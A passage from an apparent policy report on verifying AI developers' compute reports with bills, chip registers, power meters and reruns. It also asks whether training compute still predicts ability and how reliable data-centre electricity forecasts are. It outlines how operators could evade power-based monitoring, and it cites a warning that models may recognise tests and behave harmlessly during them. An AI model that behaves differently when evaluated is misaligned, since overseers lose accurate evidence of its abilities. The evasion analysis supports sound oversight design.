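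In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule on cloud providers' foreign customers that would also have made providers verify those customers' identity. The rule does not appear to have become final, and it would have done little to check Halden's report because Halden could be American. Ansari describes a broader proposal under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

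Someone would still have to check the providers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest auditing the computing capacity that cloud companies allot to customers. Their proposal concerns export controls, but an auditor could use the same allocation logs and billing records to check a compute report. They rate the method as new and of medium effectiveness, and think the United States could introduce it within about a year. However, the United States has no system for accrediting the auditors, and its export rules do not yet cover access to chips through the cloud.

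For chips that a company owns, officials can use sales records instead of rental bills. If manufacturers and resellers had sold Halden 100,000 chips and Halden reported owning 80,000, officials could ask about the other 20,000. Documents become less reliable as chips pass through several resellers, and Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as having low effectiveness on their own. Export records also show how many chips a buyer has received, which may differ from how many it still has. A proposed permanent register would solve this by tracking every advanced chip from factory to scrapyard.

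Inspectors can visit a building and compare serial numbers with the register. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective but expensive, and inspectors can still be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with a scheme to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men filled a site with non-working replica servers with genuine-looking labels, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors can guard against this by switching the machines on, which would show that the chips exist and work but not how the company had used them over the previous three months.

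### Electricity meters

Electricity use is useful to inspectors because a meter outside the building can measure it without relying on the company's software. Annual totals reveal little about what a site is doing, but a meter that takes readings often enough can detect the repeated rise and fall in power use when chips train a large model together. The chips calculate and then exchange results in rounds that each last about a second, and power use rises and falls with each round.

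Kimpson and colleagues built a method to find this rhythm in a data centre's power supply even when its pace drifts. In simulations with a meter taking at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per round was effective. This concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87% of these runs.

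In small training experiments, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result, so a company using it to hide a run of 10^26 operations might need two or three times as many. These findings partly answer Ansari's April 2026 complaint that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use.

The evidence so far comes from a mathematical model of a data centre. Nobody has shown that the method works on a real building with cooling systems, batteries and thousands of unrelated jobs. Other software with a similar rhythm can also trigger an alarm, so an alarm would justify a visit rather than a penalty.

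Detecting that a company is training a model is easier than finding out how much computing it uses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether energy use can reveal that amount, using measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose Halden declares a job that could plausibly take anywhere from 60 to 100 megawatt-hours. It can do the job with 60, use 40 for hidden work, and show the inspector a meter reading of 100, which is plausible for the declared job alone.

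They conclude that electricity use alone puts only a loose limit on how much computing a company could hide. The limit is much tighter if an inspector can rerun the declared work under the same conditions and measure how much electricity it uses. A company's electricity bill is therefore more useful for detecting a report that is off by a factor of ten than one that is off by half.

Sensors closer to the chips are better at checking declared workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current chips drew while idle and while answering requests (inference), then looked for departures from that recording. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

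An inspector would need many such sensors, and at that rate 1,000 of them would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour. An operator could also defeat a sensor by secretly training a model while the inspector records "normal" work, because the sensor would then treat training as normal and raise no alarm later. To prevent this, inspectors would have to supervise the recording, for example by supplying the work themselves.

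### Re-running the work and counting inside the chip

An inspector can also check a sample of the work. If a second machine can reproduce a model's answers exactly, the company can hand over records of a few randomly chosen batches for the inspector to rerun. This would help check allocation reports, in which companies may be tempted to report research as customer service. A company that had invented customer requests to hide research would fail the test whenever the sample included a false record.

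Rerunning a sample of a company's declared work takes little computing power. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), checking 50 batches a day would take about 0.001% of the computing power used by a large service that routes requests to AI models. A pessimistic estimate, with more and longer batches, is 0.16%. Depending on the assumptions, between three and about 275 ordinary server processors would be enough. A sample can show that declared work took place, but it cannot rule out that the company also did undeclared work.

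*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to look for undeclared work. The inspector would record a timestamped fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The fingerprint does not reveal the data, but the inspector could later ask the company to show that its declared work accounts for all the traffic. A hidden training run on data already in the building might cause little traffic, although the company would have to move the finished model out to use it elsewhere.

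Training is harder to repeat because a full run takes months. In schemes called proof of learning, the developer saves copies of the model's weights along the way. An inspector picks two neighbouring copies, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later copy. Ansari thinks these schemes still need research before a regulator could rely on them. The schemes also check only the runs a company has declared.

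Counters inside the chips would in principle measure computing use most directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. But engineers designed them to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's control software, so a dishonest owner might be able to change the readings. Honest companies could still use them to measure utilisation instead of estimating it.

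Several groups have proposed counters that resist tampering. One design puts a separate processor between the AI chip and the outside world, in a sealed case that destroys its secret keys if someone opens it. The processor would keep a signed count of operations that an inspector could trust without seeing the model. Laws that take effect in 2027 will have to work without such features. Researchers whom Ansari cites estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

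Ansari argues that inspectors only need hardware that reveals tampering, not hardware that makes it impossible. Nuclear inspectors likewise use seals that a determined person can break, but not without leaving traces. This lower standard seems reasonable for companies that face fines and lawsuits if officials find a broken seal, but less so for a government hiding a military project.

### A trial with known answers

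A trial could settle much of the dispute over measurement. Five or six developers would each give independent auditors the design, chip logs and bills for a finished training run, but not their own calculation of the total computing power used. Two teams of auditors would separately estimate that total for each run. The runs should include a mixture of experts, a model with a lot of reinforcement learning and a distilled model, because the simple formulas are most likely to fail on these. If the teams' estimates were within 30% of each other and of the company's figure, the Commission's margin would be realistic. If they differed by a factor of three, regulators would need stricter counting rules before comparing companies.

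A second trial would have to include deliberate cheating. A developer or public research centre could understate some of its runs and hide others on a real cluster, while inspectors used meters, bills and sales records to look for them. The inspectors should not be told how many such runs there were, or whether there were any, so that the trial also measured how often they accused an honest operator. The hidden runs could be small and do useful work, which would keep the cost down.

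No regulator appears to have organised either trial. The Commission is best placed to start with the first because it can already demand developers' records and set a common method for calculating their figures. The second matters most for California if SB 27's cap on research computing becomes law.

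## Whether training compute still identifies the AI systems that matter

Even perfectly measured figures help officials only if training compute indicates what a model can do. It was a fairly good indicator when legislators chose their thresholds in 2023 and 2024. The link has since weakened, which harms laws that only set a threshold more than laws that collect figures.

### Why legislators chose training compute

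The reasoning began with scaling laws. Around 2020, researchers found that a language model gets better at predicting text, by a predictable amount, as developers increase its size, training data and training compute. Osogami (2025) explains in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that compute was a good guide to most language models because they shared one basic design, the Transformer, and differed mainly in size and amount of data.

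Compute was also a practical measure because officials can learn the amount before there is a model to test. Belfield (2024) relies on compute for this reason in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He assumes, however, that progress will keep depending mainly on more computing power, and accepts that the case for using compute becomes much weaker if scaling laws fail or algorithms improve significantly.

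Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. She wanted thresholds to change along with data, training methods and model designs, and wanted regulators to test models for specific risks as well.

Heim and Koessler argue that a training compute threshold is only a first filter. The EU's AI Act, which is in force, works roughly this way: the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. This process is much better at removing harmless large models than at catching dangerous small ones, because developers have a strong incentive to contest the classification of a harmless model, while officials may never hear of a dangerous model below the threshold.

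Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, worry that thresholds also distort development. A company might stop training just below the threshold and release a more error-prone model than it otherwise would have. That seems unlikely at the frontier, where reporting costs a tiny fraction of what a training run costs and a weaker model loses customers. It is more plausible for a smaller company with a model near the threshold.

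### How quickly the compute for a given ability falls

Better data, model designs and training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations, and the compute needed to match it falls by two-thirds each year. A smaller rival could match it with 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost would fall from $69 million to about $7.7 million over those two years.

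California's SB 53 is in force and uses 10^26 operations only as a threshold. If the rival had trained no larger model, the law would not apply to it. The rival would then not have to report safety incidents, even though its model could do everything that Halden's could. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations would still cover the model, but barely. Five weeks later, a developer could match Halden's model with fewer operations than that.

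Threefold a year is a cautious assumption. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about three to four times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about six. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) considers only how fast others can match an existing ability, and gets 16 or 60 depending on how it averages the data.

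The table applies each rate to Halden's model. The last column assumes a 60-day run on the type of chip Halden used, at 40% of the chip's maximum speed. Under these assumptions, the model would originally have needed about 24,000 chips.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the estimate | Operations needed after two years | Chips for a 60-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2,700 |
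| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.8 × 10^24 | 670 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10^24 | 240 |
| 16 times | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, median | 3.9 × 10^23 | 94 |
| 60 times | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, weighted average | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 |

At a rate of ten times a year, the rival's 240 chips would draw about 360 kilowatts, so they could be housed in a building too small to be covered by the EU's data centre reporting scheme.

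The lower rows may overstate what a small developer can do. Some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress comes from such improvements, the averages are too high for companies with small clusters.

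Small experiments also give a lower rate. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) trained models with up to 10^19 operations, using the public data and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. The experiments left out reinforcement learning and other later training, which have produced much of the recent progress.

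The range is wide partly because companies rarely disclose their training compute. Outside researchers have to estimate it for a small number of models and then fit a trend. Compulsory reporting would improve these estimates, which critics use to argue against compute thresholds.

These trends make a fixed threshold much less useful, but they do less harm to the value of recording each model's compute total. An official who sees that a new model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations can adjust for two years of progress and recognise that it may match Halden's. The EU's technical files would allow this, because developers must keep them for models far below 10^25. The American order of 2023, no longer in force, would not have helped, because its reporting duty for general models began at 10^26.

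### Whether to raise or lower a threshold

Developers are using more compute, but they need less of it to reach any given level of ability. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Legislators therefore face pressure both to raise compute thresholds and to lower them. Belfield expected thresholds to rise so that they would always cover a few leading models. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold for catastrophically dangerous models must fall as developers learn to train them with less compute.

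A threshold that started at 10^26 and followed the frontier would reach 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. One that followed the compute needed for a fixed ability would fall to 1.1 × 10^25, at the cautious threefold rate. The first would be 225 times the second, so a fixed number can't serve either purpose for long. Following the frontier makes sense if the main danger is that a new ability appears before anyone has prepared for it, but the threshold has to fall if the danger is that more people acquire a known ability, such as help with making a biological weapon.

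Lowering the threshold works only for a limited time. One of Halden's chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^22 operations in a year. If the computing needed to train a given ability fell threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would come within reach of that single chip in about seven and a half years, or in under four if it fell tenfold each year. *The Closing Window* predicts that compute-based regulation will become infeasible at around that point. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer chip were a year or less behind the frontier. However, running a model takes far less computing than training it, so training those models may still have required a large cluster.

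### How many models are above the thresholds

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and the number has probably not risen above 15 since. Outside estimates still put the training compute of even Mistral AI's and Cohere's models below 10^26 operations.

The number of models has grown faster than the number of companies, because the same few companies keep releasing new ones. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, by June 2025. Two months earlier, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning had forecast 103 to 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. To get from 30 models to the forecast range for the EU threshold, developers would have to add 21 to 79 a year.

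It is too early to judge that forecast, and outsiders cannot reliably count the models above 10^25 FLOP today because developers keep details of their training secret. The European Commission could count more accurately, since developers must notify it of every such model that falls under the Act. It could also see how many of these models are close to the frontier and how many only match what the leaders could do two years ago.

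Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. They expected a threshold covering every new model within a factor of ten of that run to capture only 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep the workload steady for a regulator interested in frontier models. But the regulator would need compute reports to know the size of the largest run and set the threshold, whereas a fixed threshold can be set without them.

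### Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. OpenAI published figures that show how much reinforcement learning can change a model. Pachocki (2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

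The same record suggests that pretraining at OpenAI improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best capability scores across the industry began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models spread.

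SB 53 and the AI Act both count reinforcement learning towards their thresholds, so a developer can't avoid them by moving compute to that stage. But total compute is a weaker indicator of a model's abilities than it used to be. Suppose Halden trains two models with 10^26 operations each, spending 5% on reinforcement learning for one and 40% for the other. The models could have very different abilities, and a report that listed the compute used at each stage would distinguish them, while a threshold or a single total would not.

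Inference compute is a bigger gap because training-compute thresholds and reports both leave it out. Caputo (2025) warned early on, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that the shift to reasoning during inference undermined laws that assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs.

A threshold for inference would be hard to write. Osogami gives several reasons: researchers know less about how ability grows with inference compute, many copies of an agent can work on one problem, and an agent can store a result and use it in another run. Some agents may also keep learning as they work, which blurs the line between inference and training. These problems matter less for a company-wide report than for a limit on each run, because a company can add up its chip-hours for running models without deciding where one run ends and another begins.

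Falling prices complicate those reports too. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on a science exam at an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. These are prices for running models, so they reflect profit margins and chip prices as well as compute. They do not show that training became cheaper at the same rate.

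Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked posted prices across 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year. The price of a completed task, however, stopped falling because reasoning models produced more text for each task. Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu follows the market as a whole. Either way, a company could report the same inference compute two years in a row and get far more work out of it in the second. This makes reports of total inference compute harder to interpret but doesn't affect a threshold for training compute.

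Distillation makes compute thresholds and training totals less informative, because a model that learns from a larger one gains abilities that its own training compute does not reflect. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, a distilled model kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 and before its later amendment, covered distilled models if training the teacher had taken over 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. An Arizona bill has the same test, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn. The test works if the company knows and admits which model it used as a teacher.

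### What the fall in pretraining loss shows

Pretraining has recently started to improve faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for the evaluation organisation METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

If OpenAI achieved this mainly through better methods, compute has become a much worse guide to what its models can do. But the company may instead have used more compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once on much larger clusters. If so, the fast decline came from a backlog and should not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI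 measured it.

The loss figures alone don't show whether models improved because of better methods or larger training runs. Finding out would require comparing each model's training compute with its loss. If compute rose a hundredfold between two models, the larger run could explain most of the improvement, but if compute only doubled, better methods would be the more likely cause. The analysis therefore weakens the case for a fixed threshold, at least if better methods explain the improvement, and gives officials a new reason to collect training compute totals.

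Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on loss. A METR employee, speaking personally and quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, considers loss a much better basis than compute alone because it also reflects gains in efficiency. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Loss scores from different companies are also hard to compare, since each company splits text into tokens differently and trains on different data.

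Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses 19 open reasoning models to test how much loss leaves out. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate for the best open models overall. If closed models behave the same way, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov doubts anyone can assume they do. A compute total includes reinforcement learning, which loss leaves out, but it doesn't reflect better methods, as loss does.

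### Duties based on money, tests or autonomy

A law can instead select companies by their size. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, would use research spending of over $1 billion. These tests remain effective as training becomes more efficient, because the leading companies respond to cheaper training by doing more of it. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and related infrastructure in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. A company-wide duty can also cover reinforcement learning, inference and internal use without a separate threshold for each.

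But a spending test, like the 10^26 threshold, would miss the rival that matched Halden for $7.7 million. It suits legislators who worry more about what the leading developers will do next than about who can copy them.

SB 27's sponsors combine company size with compute reports because a company's budget does not show whether its chips are used for research or for serving customers. A law meant only to make large companies publish safety frameworks could omit the reports and identify those companies by the revenue in their accounts.

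Tests of ability come closest to measuring what officials care about. President Trump's voluntary scheme of June 2026 uses them and has no compute threshold. But tests still come after training, and somebody has to decide which models to test, which led Belfield to favour compute in 2024. Osogami warns that models may also recognise a test and behave harmlessly during it. Belfield wants both tests and compute reports, with notice before large training runs and, later, usage reports from the largest data centres. For testing alone, a brief notice would probably be enough, since it would tell testers when to prepare.

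Osogami would regulate agents by how long they act without human involvement. In the simplest version, an agent may take a thousand steps in a row only if there is good evidence that sequences of 999 steps carry very little risk. The rule applies however the developer built the agent, so developers could not avoid it by using distillation or extra inference. Inspectors would need logs of agents' actions, and compute reports would add little. It is hard to judge when the evidence from shorter sequences is good enough, particularly for agents doing long tasks in unfamiliar settings. Osogami concedes that training compute is among the most reliable measures available for most existing language models.

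### Setting reported compute against measured ability

Much of this dispute is about numbers that regulators could collect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* already has a suitable method, which scores many models on a single scale of capability and estimates how the score depends on training compute and release date. Multiplying compute by about 2.7 raises the score by 0.168. At constant compute, the score rises by 0.297 a year. A year of progress therefore raises the score about as much as a sixfold increase in compute (0.297 divided by 0.168 is 1.77, and 2.7 to that power is about six), which is the estimate of yearly progress in the table.

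The Commission could repeat this with developers' own records instead of outside estimates. For each model, it would need the compute used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, the name of any teacher model, and the inference compute used in the tests. The tests should cover dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws, as well as general ones. To separate the effect of compute from that of time, the sample should include many models released in the same year, some trained with more than 10^25 operations and some with fewer.

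A threshold would still be a good filter if nearly all the models that passed a test for some dangerous ability lay above it. If a fifth of them lay below, the Commission would have to lower the threshold or select models in another way. Repeating this comparison every year would show how fast smaller models were catching up, and whether compute still predicted ability among models of the same age. If it did not, compute totals would help to explain how a company uses its resources, but officials should stop using them to choose which models to examine.

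## Whether forecasts of demand are accurate enough to use

An auditor can check reported computing use against bills and meters, but nobody can check a demand forecast until its date arrives, when officials have already acted on it. The evidence so far suggests that companies can forecast a single training run well enough for early warning. Their requests for electricity need heavy discounting, and forecasts of chip numbers five years ahead have changed too much to base a budget on. Almost all of this evidence comes from electricity networks and outside researchers. No government appears to have published a comparison of AI developers' forecasts with their later use.

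### From chips to megawatts

Suppose the invented company Halden AI plans a second building for 100,000 new chips. Each chip, with its share of the server around it, draws up to 1.4 kilowatts, so the computing equipment needs up to 140 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses add 20%, bringing the maximum to 168 megawatts.

The building will draw less than that on average, and how much less depends on what its chips do. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assumes that servers training AI models work at 80% of their capability over the year, and that servers answering users will reach 20% by 2030, because a company needs enough machines for its busiest hour. An idle AI server still draws about a fifth of its maximum power. If a working chip draws its full 1.4 kilowatts, Halden's building would average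 141 megawatts for training and 60 for answering users.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Halden's plan | Highest demand | Average in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips of 1.4 kW, used for training | 168 MW | 141 MW |
| The same chips, used for serving customers | 168 MW | 60 MW |
| Half the chips arrive six months late | 168 MW, but 84 MW until they arrive | 106 MW |
| Overhead of 14.5% instead of 20% | 160 MW | 135 MW |
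| 50,000 chips of 2 kW that do the same work | 120 MW | 101 MW |
| 100,000 chips of 2 kW that do twice the work | 240 MW | 202 MW |

In the last two rows, Halden uses the same, more efficient chip. This chip lowers Halden's demand if the company wants a fixed amount of computing and raises it if the company buys as many chips as before. Forecasters therefore have to predict business decisions as well as engineering.

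Forecasters follow the same steps for a whole country, but they replace Halden's order with market researchers' estimates of how many chips manufacturers will ship. Smith and colleagues add up the chips still in service, assuming that AI chips last five years, and forecast that American data centres will use 649 terawatt-hours (TWh, or million megawatt-hours) in 2030. The forecast falls to 578 TWh with 15% fewer AI chips, and rises to 782 TWh if servers that answer users are busier and draw more power when idle.

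The largest of these uncertainties is how companies use their chips, which only the companies know. After talking to industry experts, Smith and colleagues halved the figure previously assumed for servers that answer users, and found almost no measurements to check either figure against. Company reports on past use would therefore improve forecasts, even if the companies made none themselves.

Chip orders indicate demand only six months to two years ahead. In a talk titled *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith (2025) thought that orders and buildings under construction could support a forecast three to four years ahead, but called longer forecasts much more speculative, especially for a particular area.

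### The record of past forecasts

Some early forecasts were far too high. In 1999 an article in *Forbes* put the internet's share of American electricity at 8% and predicted that the digital economy would use half of the supply within a decade. Researchers at Berkeley Lab found the 8% figure about eight times too high. In 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that data centres could use more than 100 TWh in 2011. They used 58 TWh in 2014, according to Berkeley Lab (2025), because operators used more of their servers' capacity and moved work into more efficient buildings.

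The next error was an underestimate. In 2016 Berkeley Lab expected consumption to stay nearly flat until 2020, but it more than doubled between 2017 and 2023, largely because of AI servers. A planner who had responded to the earlier overestimates by discounting every forecast would have been badly unprepared.

The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. The gap between the low and high forecasts is larger than the data centres' total use in 2024, which the 2026 update estimates at 192 TWh. That total is at the low end of what the earlier report projected for 2024. The update's central estimate for 2028 is 464 TWh, near the middle of the earlier range. This is only mildly reassuring, because both reports use the same method and their forecasts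 for 2028 can't yet be checked against actual use.

The chip numbers behind these estimates have been much less stable. Smith and colleagues compared successive releases of the market data and found that forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 had fallen by as much as half, while expected revenue had risen. Analysts now expect fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips. They also changed what they count as one chip, which explains some of the revision. The errors partly cancel in forecasts of electricity use, because each chip draws more power, but not in forecasts of chip numbers.

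The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres' electricity use grew by 17% worldwide in 2025, in line with the agency's projections. The agency's projection for 2030 barely changed, rising from 945 TWh in the 2025 report to 950 TWh, as *The IEA Weighs in* notes. This is the best result in the record, but it covers only one year, in which most of the new buildings were already under construction, and the agency also had to estimate actual use.

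Worldwide totals may be easier to predict than company plans because suppliers can equip only so many buildings. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) presents the IEA's timeline, running from two to six years, for bottlenecks including transformers, gas turbines and grid connections. A company can announce a building without having any of these. But similar methods can give very different national totals. The IEA's 2025 projection of electricity use by American data centres in 2030 was about 430 TWh, a third below Berkeley Lab's central estimate. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to assumptions about chip shipments.

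### Why companies ask for more than they use

A company may request more electricity than it needs because doing so has usually cost little, and if it requests too little, it may wait years for more. Halden, for example, might request 250 megawatts for its 168-megawatt building in case it expands. If it sent the same request to several networks, its requests would total several times that amount.

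Some of the excess arises because data centre operators want spare capacity for equipment failures and maintenance, and because they fill new buildings gradually. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres use only about half of their grid connection capacity, though they say the figure is poorly documented. If a customer uses half of its connection, the network company can't tell from that alone whether the customer exaggerated its demand.

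### How far Texas discounts requests

Some of the best evidence comes from Texas, where the main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), has compared requests for power with what happened. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) reports that data centres due to open between 2022 and 2024 drew 49.8% of the power requested for them. New large customers of all kinds started about 220 days late on average.

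ERCOT applies a further discount to projects supported only by an "officer letter", in which an executive of the network company vouches for demand that may have no signed agreement. By February 2025, 55.4% of the load due from such projects in 2024 was in service. ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) multiplies the two percentages, so a 100-megawatt data centre with an officer letter counts as 27.6 megawatts. Halden's 168 megawatts would count as 46 with a letter and in full with a signed contract.

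These discounts are rough. A building due in December 2024 had only two months to start up before ERCOT measured it, so the ratios may be too low for planning five years ahead. Multiplying the ratios together may also count part of the same shortfall twice. But the results were worse without any discount. A 2023 state law led ERCOT to include demand that had no signed agreement, and the network companies' forecast of data centre growth by 2030 then rose from 30 to 78 gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts) in a year. With the officer letters included, ERCOT's planning report showed generating capacity 6.2% short of demand in a critical hour of summer 2026. That summer, ERCOT (2026) put the risk of having to declare an emergency in July at under 1%. New power plants and batteries may explain part of the difference.

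The state's Public Utility Commission let ERCOT use lower figures for its 2025 plan, S&P Global reported. ERCOT cut the network companies' forecast of peak demand in 2031 from 218 gigawatts to between 150 and 156.

The same problem returned on a larger scale in 2026. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gives a preliminary peak of 368 gigawatts in 2032, more than four times the state's record. ERCOT warned that the forecast "is not a prediction of what will be built". In April, ERCOT (2026) counted requests for 446 gigawatts by 2033. Companies had submitted no studies for 321 gigawatts of that total, and projects totalling only 5.9 gigawatts were already drawing power. By comparison, Smith and colleagues estimate that all data centres in the United States will together need about 148 gigawatts of grid connections in 2030.

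In June, the commission replaced the 368-gigawatt forecast with one that counts only projects with completed studies. ERCOT had also offered to discount the original forecast based on past experience. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) reports that about 205 gigawatts had qualified for the next round of study by late July, including 65 gigawatts from the most mature projects. The 205-gigawatt total is still more than twice the record peak, so studies alone filter out only some of the excess.

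Governor Greg Abbott then ordered ERCOT to verify data centre requests before advancing them (ERCOT, *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes*, 2026). Projects that do not disclose their owners and finances could lose access to the grid (Patel, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, 2026). This audit covers 250 to 300 projects with about 200 gigawatts of future demand (ABC13 Houston, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, 2026). ERCOT also planned to survey more than 400 data centres (Weber, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026). It aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026), but does not appear to have published results yet.

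Electricity demand in Texas is still growing. For six weeks from late July 2026, average weekly peaks exceeded a record set in 2023, as DiGangi (2026) reports in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*, so planners who ignored every uncertain request would build too little.

### Ways to make forecasts more honest

Deposits discourage exaggerated requests by making them expensive. Texas's minimum study fee of $100,000 is trivial for Halden, because the building's hardware alone would cost $3 billion if its chips cost $30,000 each. Ohio's regulator went further in 2025, approving terms that require large new data centres in the utility AEP Ohio's area to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. Requests there then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some genuine projects may have left too, since such a commitment is harder for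 a start-up than for a large company.

Texas also requires large customers to disclose similar requests elsewhere, which reveals duplicates but not a single request that is too big. Comparing forecasts with actual use can correct for both. A Texas rule quoted by Texas Scorecard lets ERCOT ask for a change to its forecast based on "actual historical realization rates or other objective, credible, independent information". Officials could also make this comparison for each company. If Halden had used half of what it forecast three times in a row, they could halve its next forecast, although a new company would have no record to compare.

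Officials who discount forecasts to correct for exaggeration should not use the discounted figures to decide how much power a customer gets, because that would give customers a reason to exaggerate. If Halden knew that the network would grant only half of any request, it could ask for 336 megawatts to get 168.

If companies report a range with a stated confidence, officials can see which forecasts are guesses. Halden might give an 80% chance that its building will draw between 100 and 170 megawatts in January 2029. Officials could check such forecasts over time by seeing whether about eight in ten outcomes fall inside the ranges. They could not assume that errors cancel when they add up the companies' forecasts, because a shortage of memory chips would delay every company at once.

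Companies also need some protection for honest mistakes. If Halden risked a fine whenever it missed a forecast, it would report only the projects it was certain to build, and planners would get an underestimate. Since 1995, American securities law has shielded listed companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong, if the companies label the forecasts as such and warn investors what could change. A compute-reporting law could similarly punish only forecasts that a company knew to be false, and require an update when plans change.

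| Remedy | Main weakness | Where it is law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits and minimum payments | Harder for small companies | Texas, and AEP Ohio's area under terms set by the regulator |
| Disclosure of duplicate requests | Misses a single inflated request | Texas |
| Comparison with actual use | Past ratios may not fit new projects | Texas, for the state's overall forecast |
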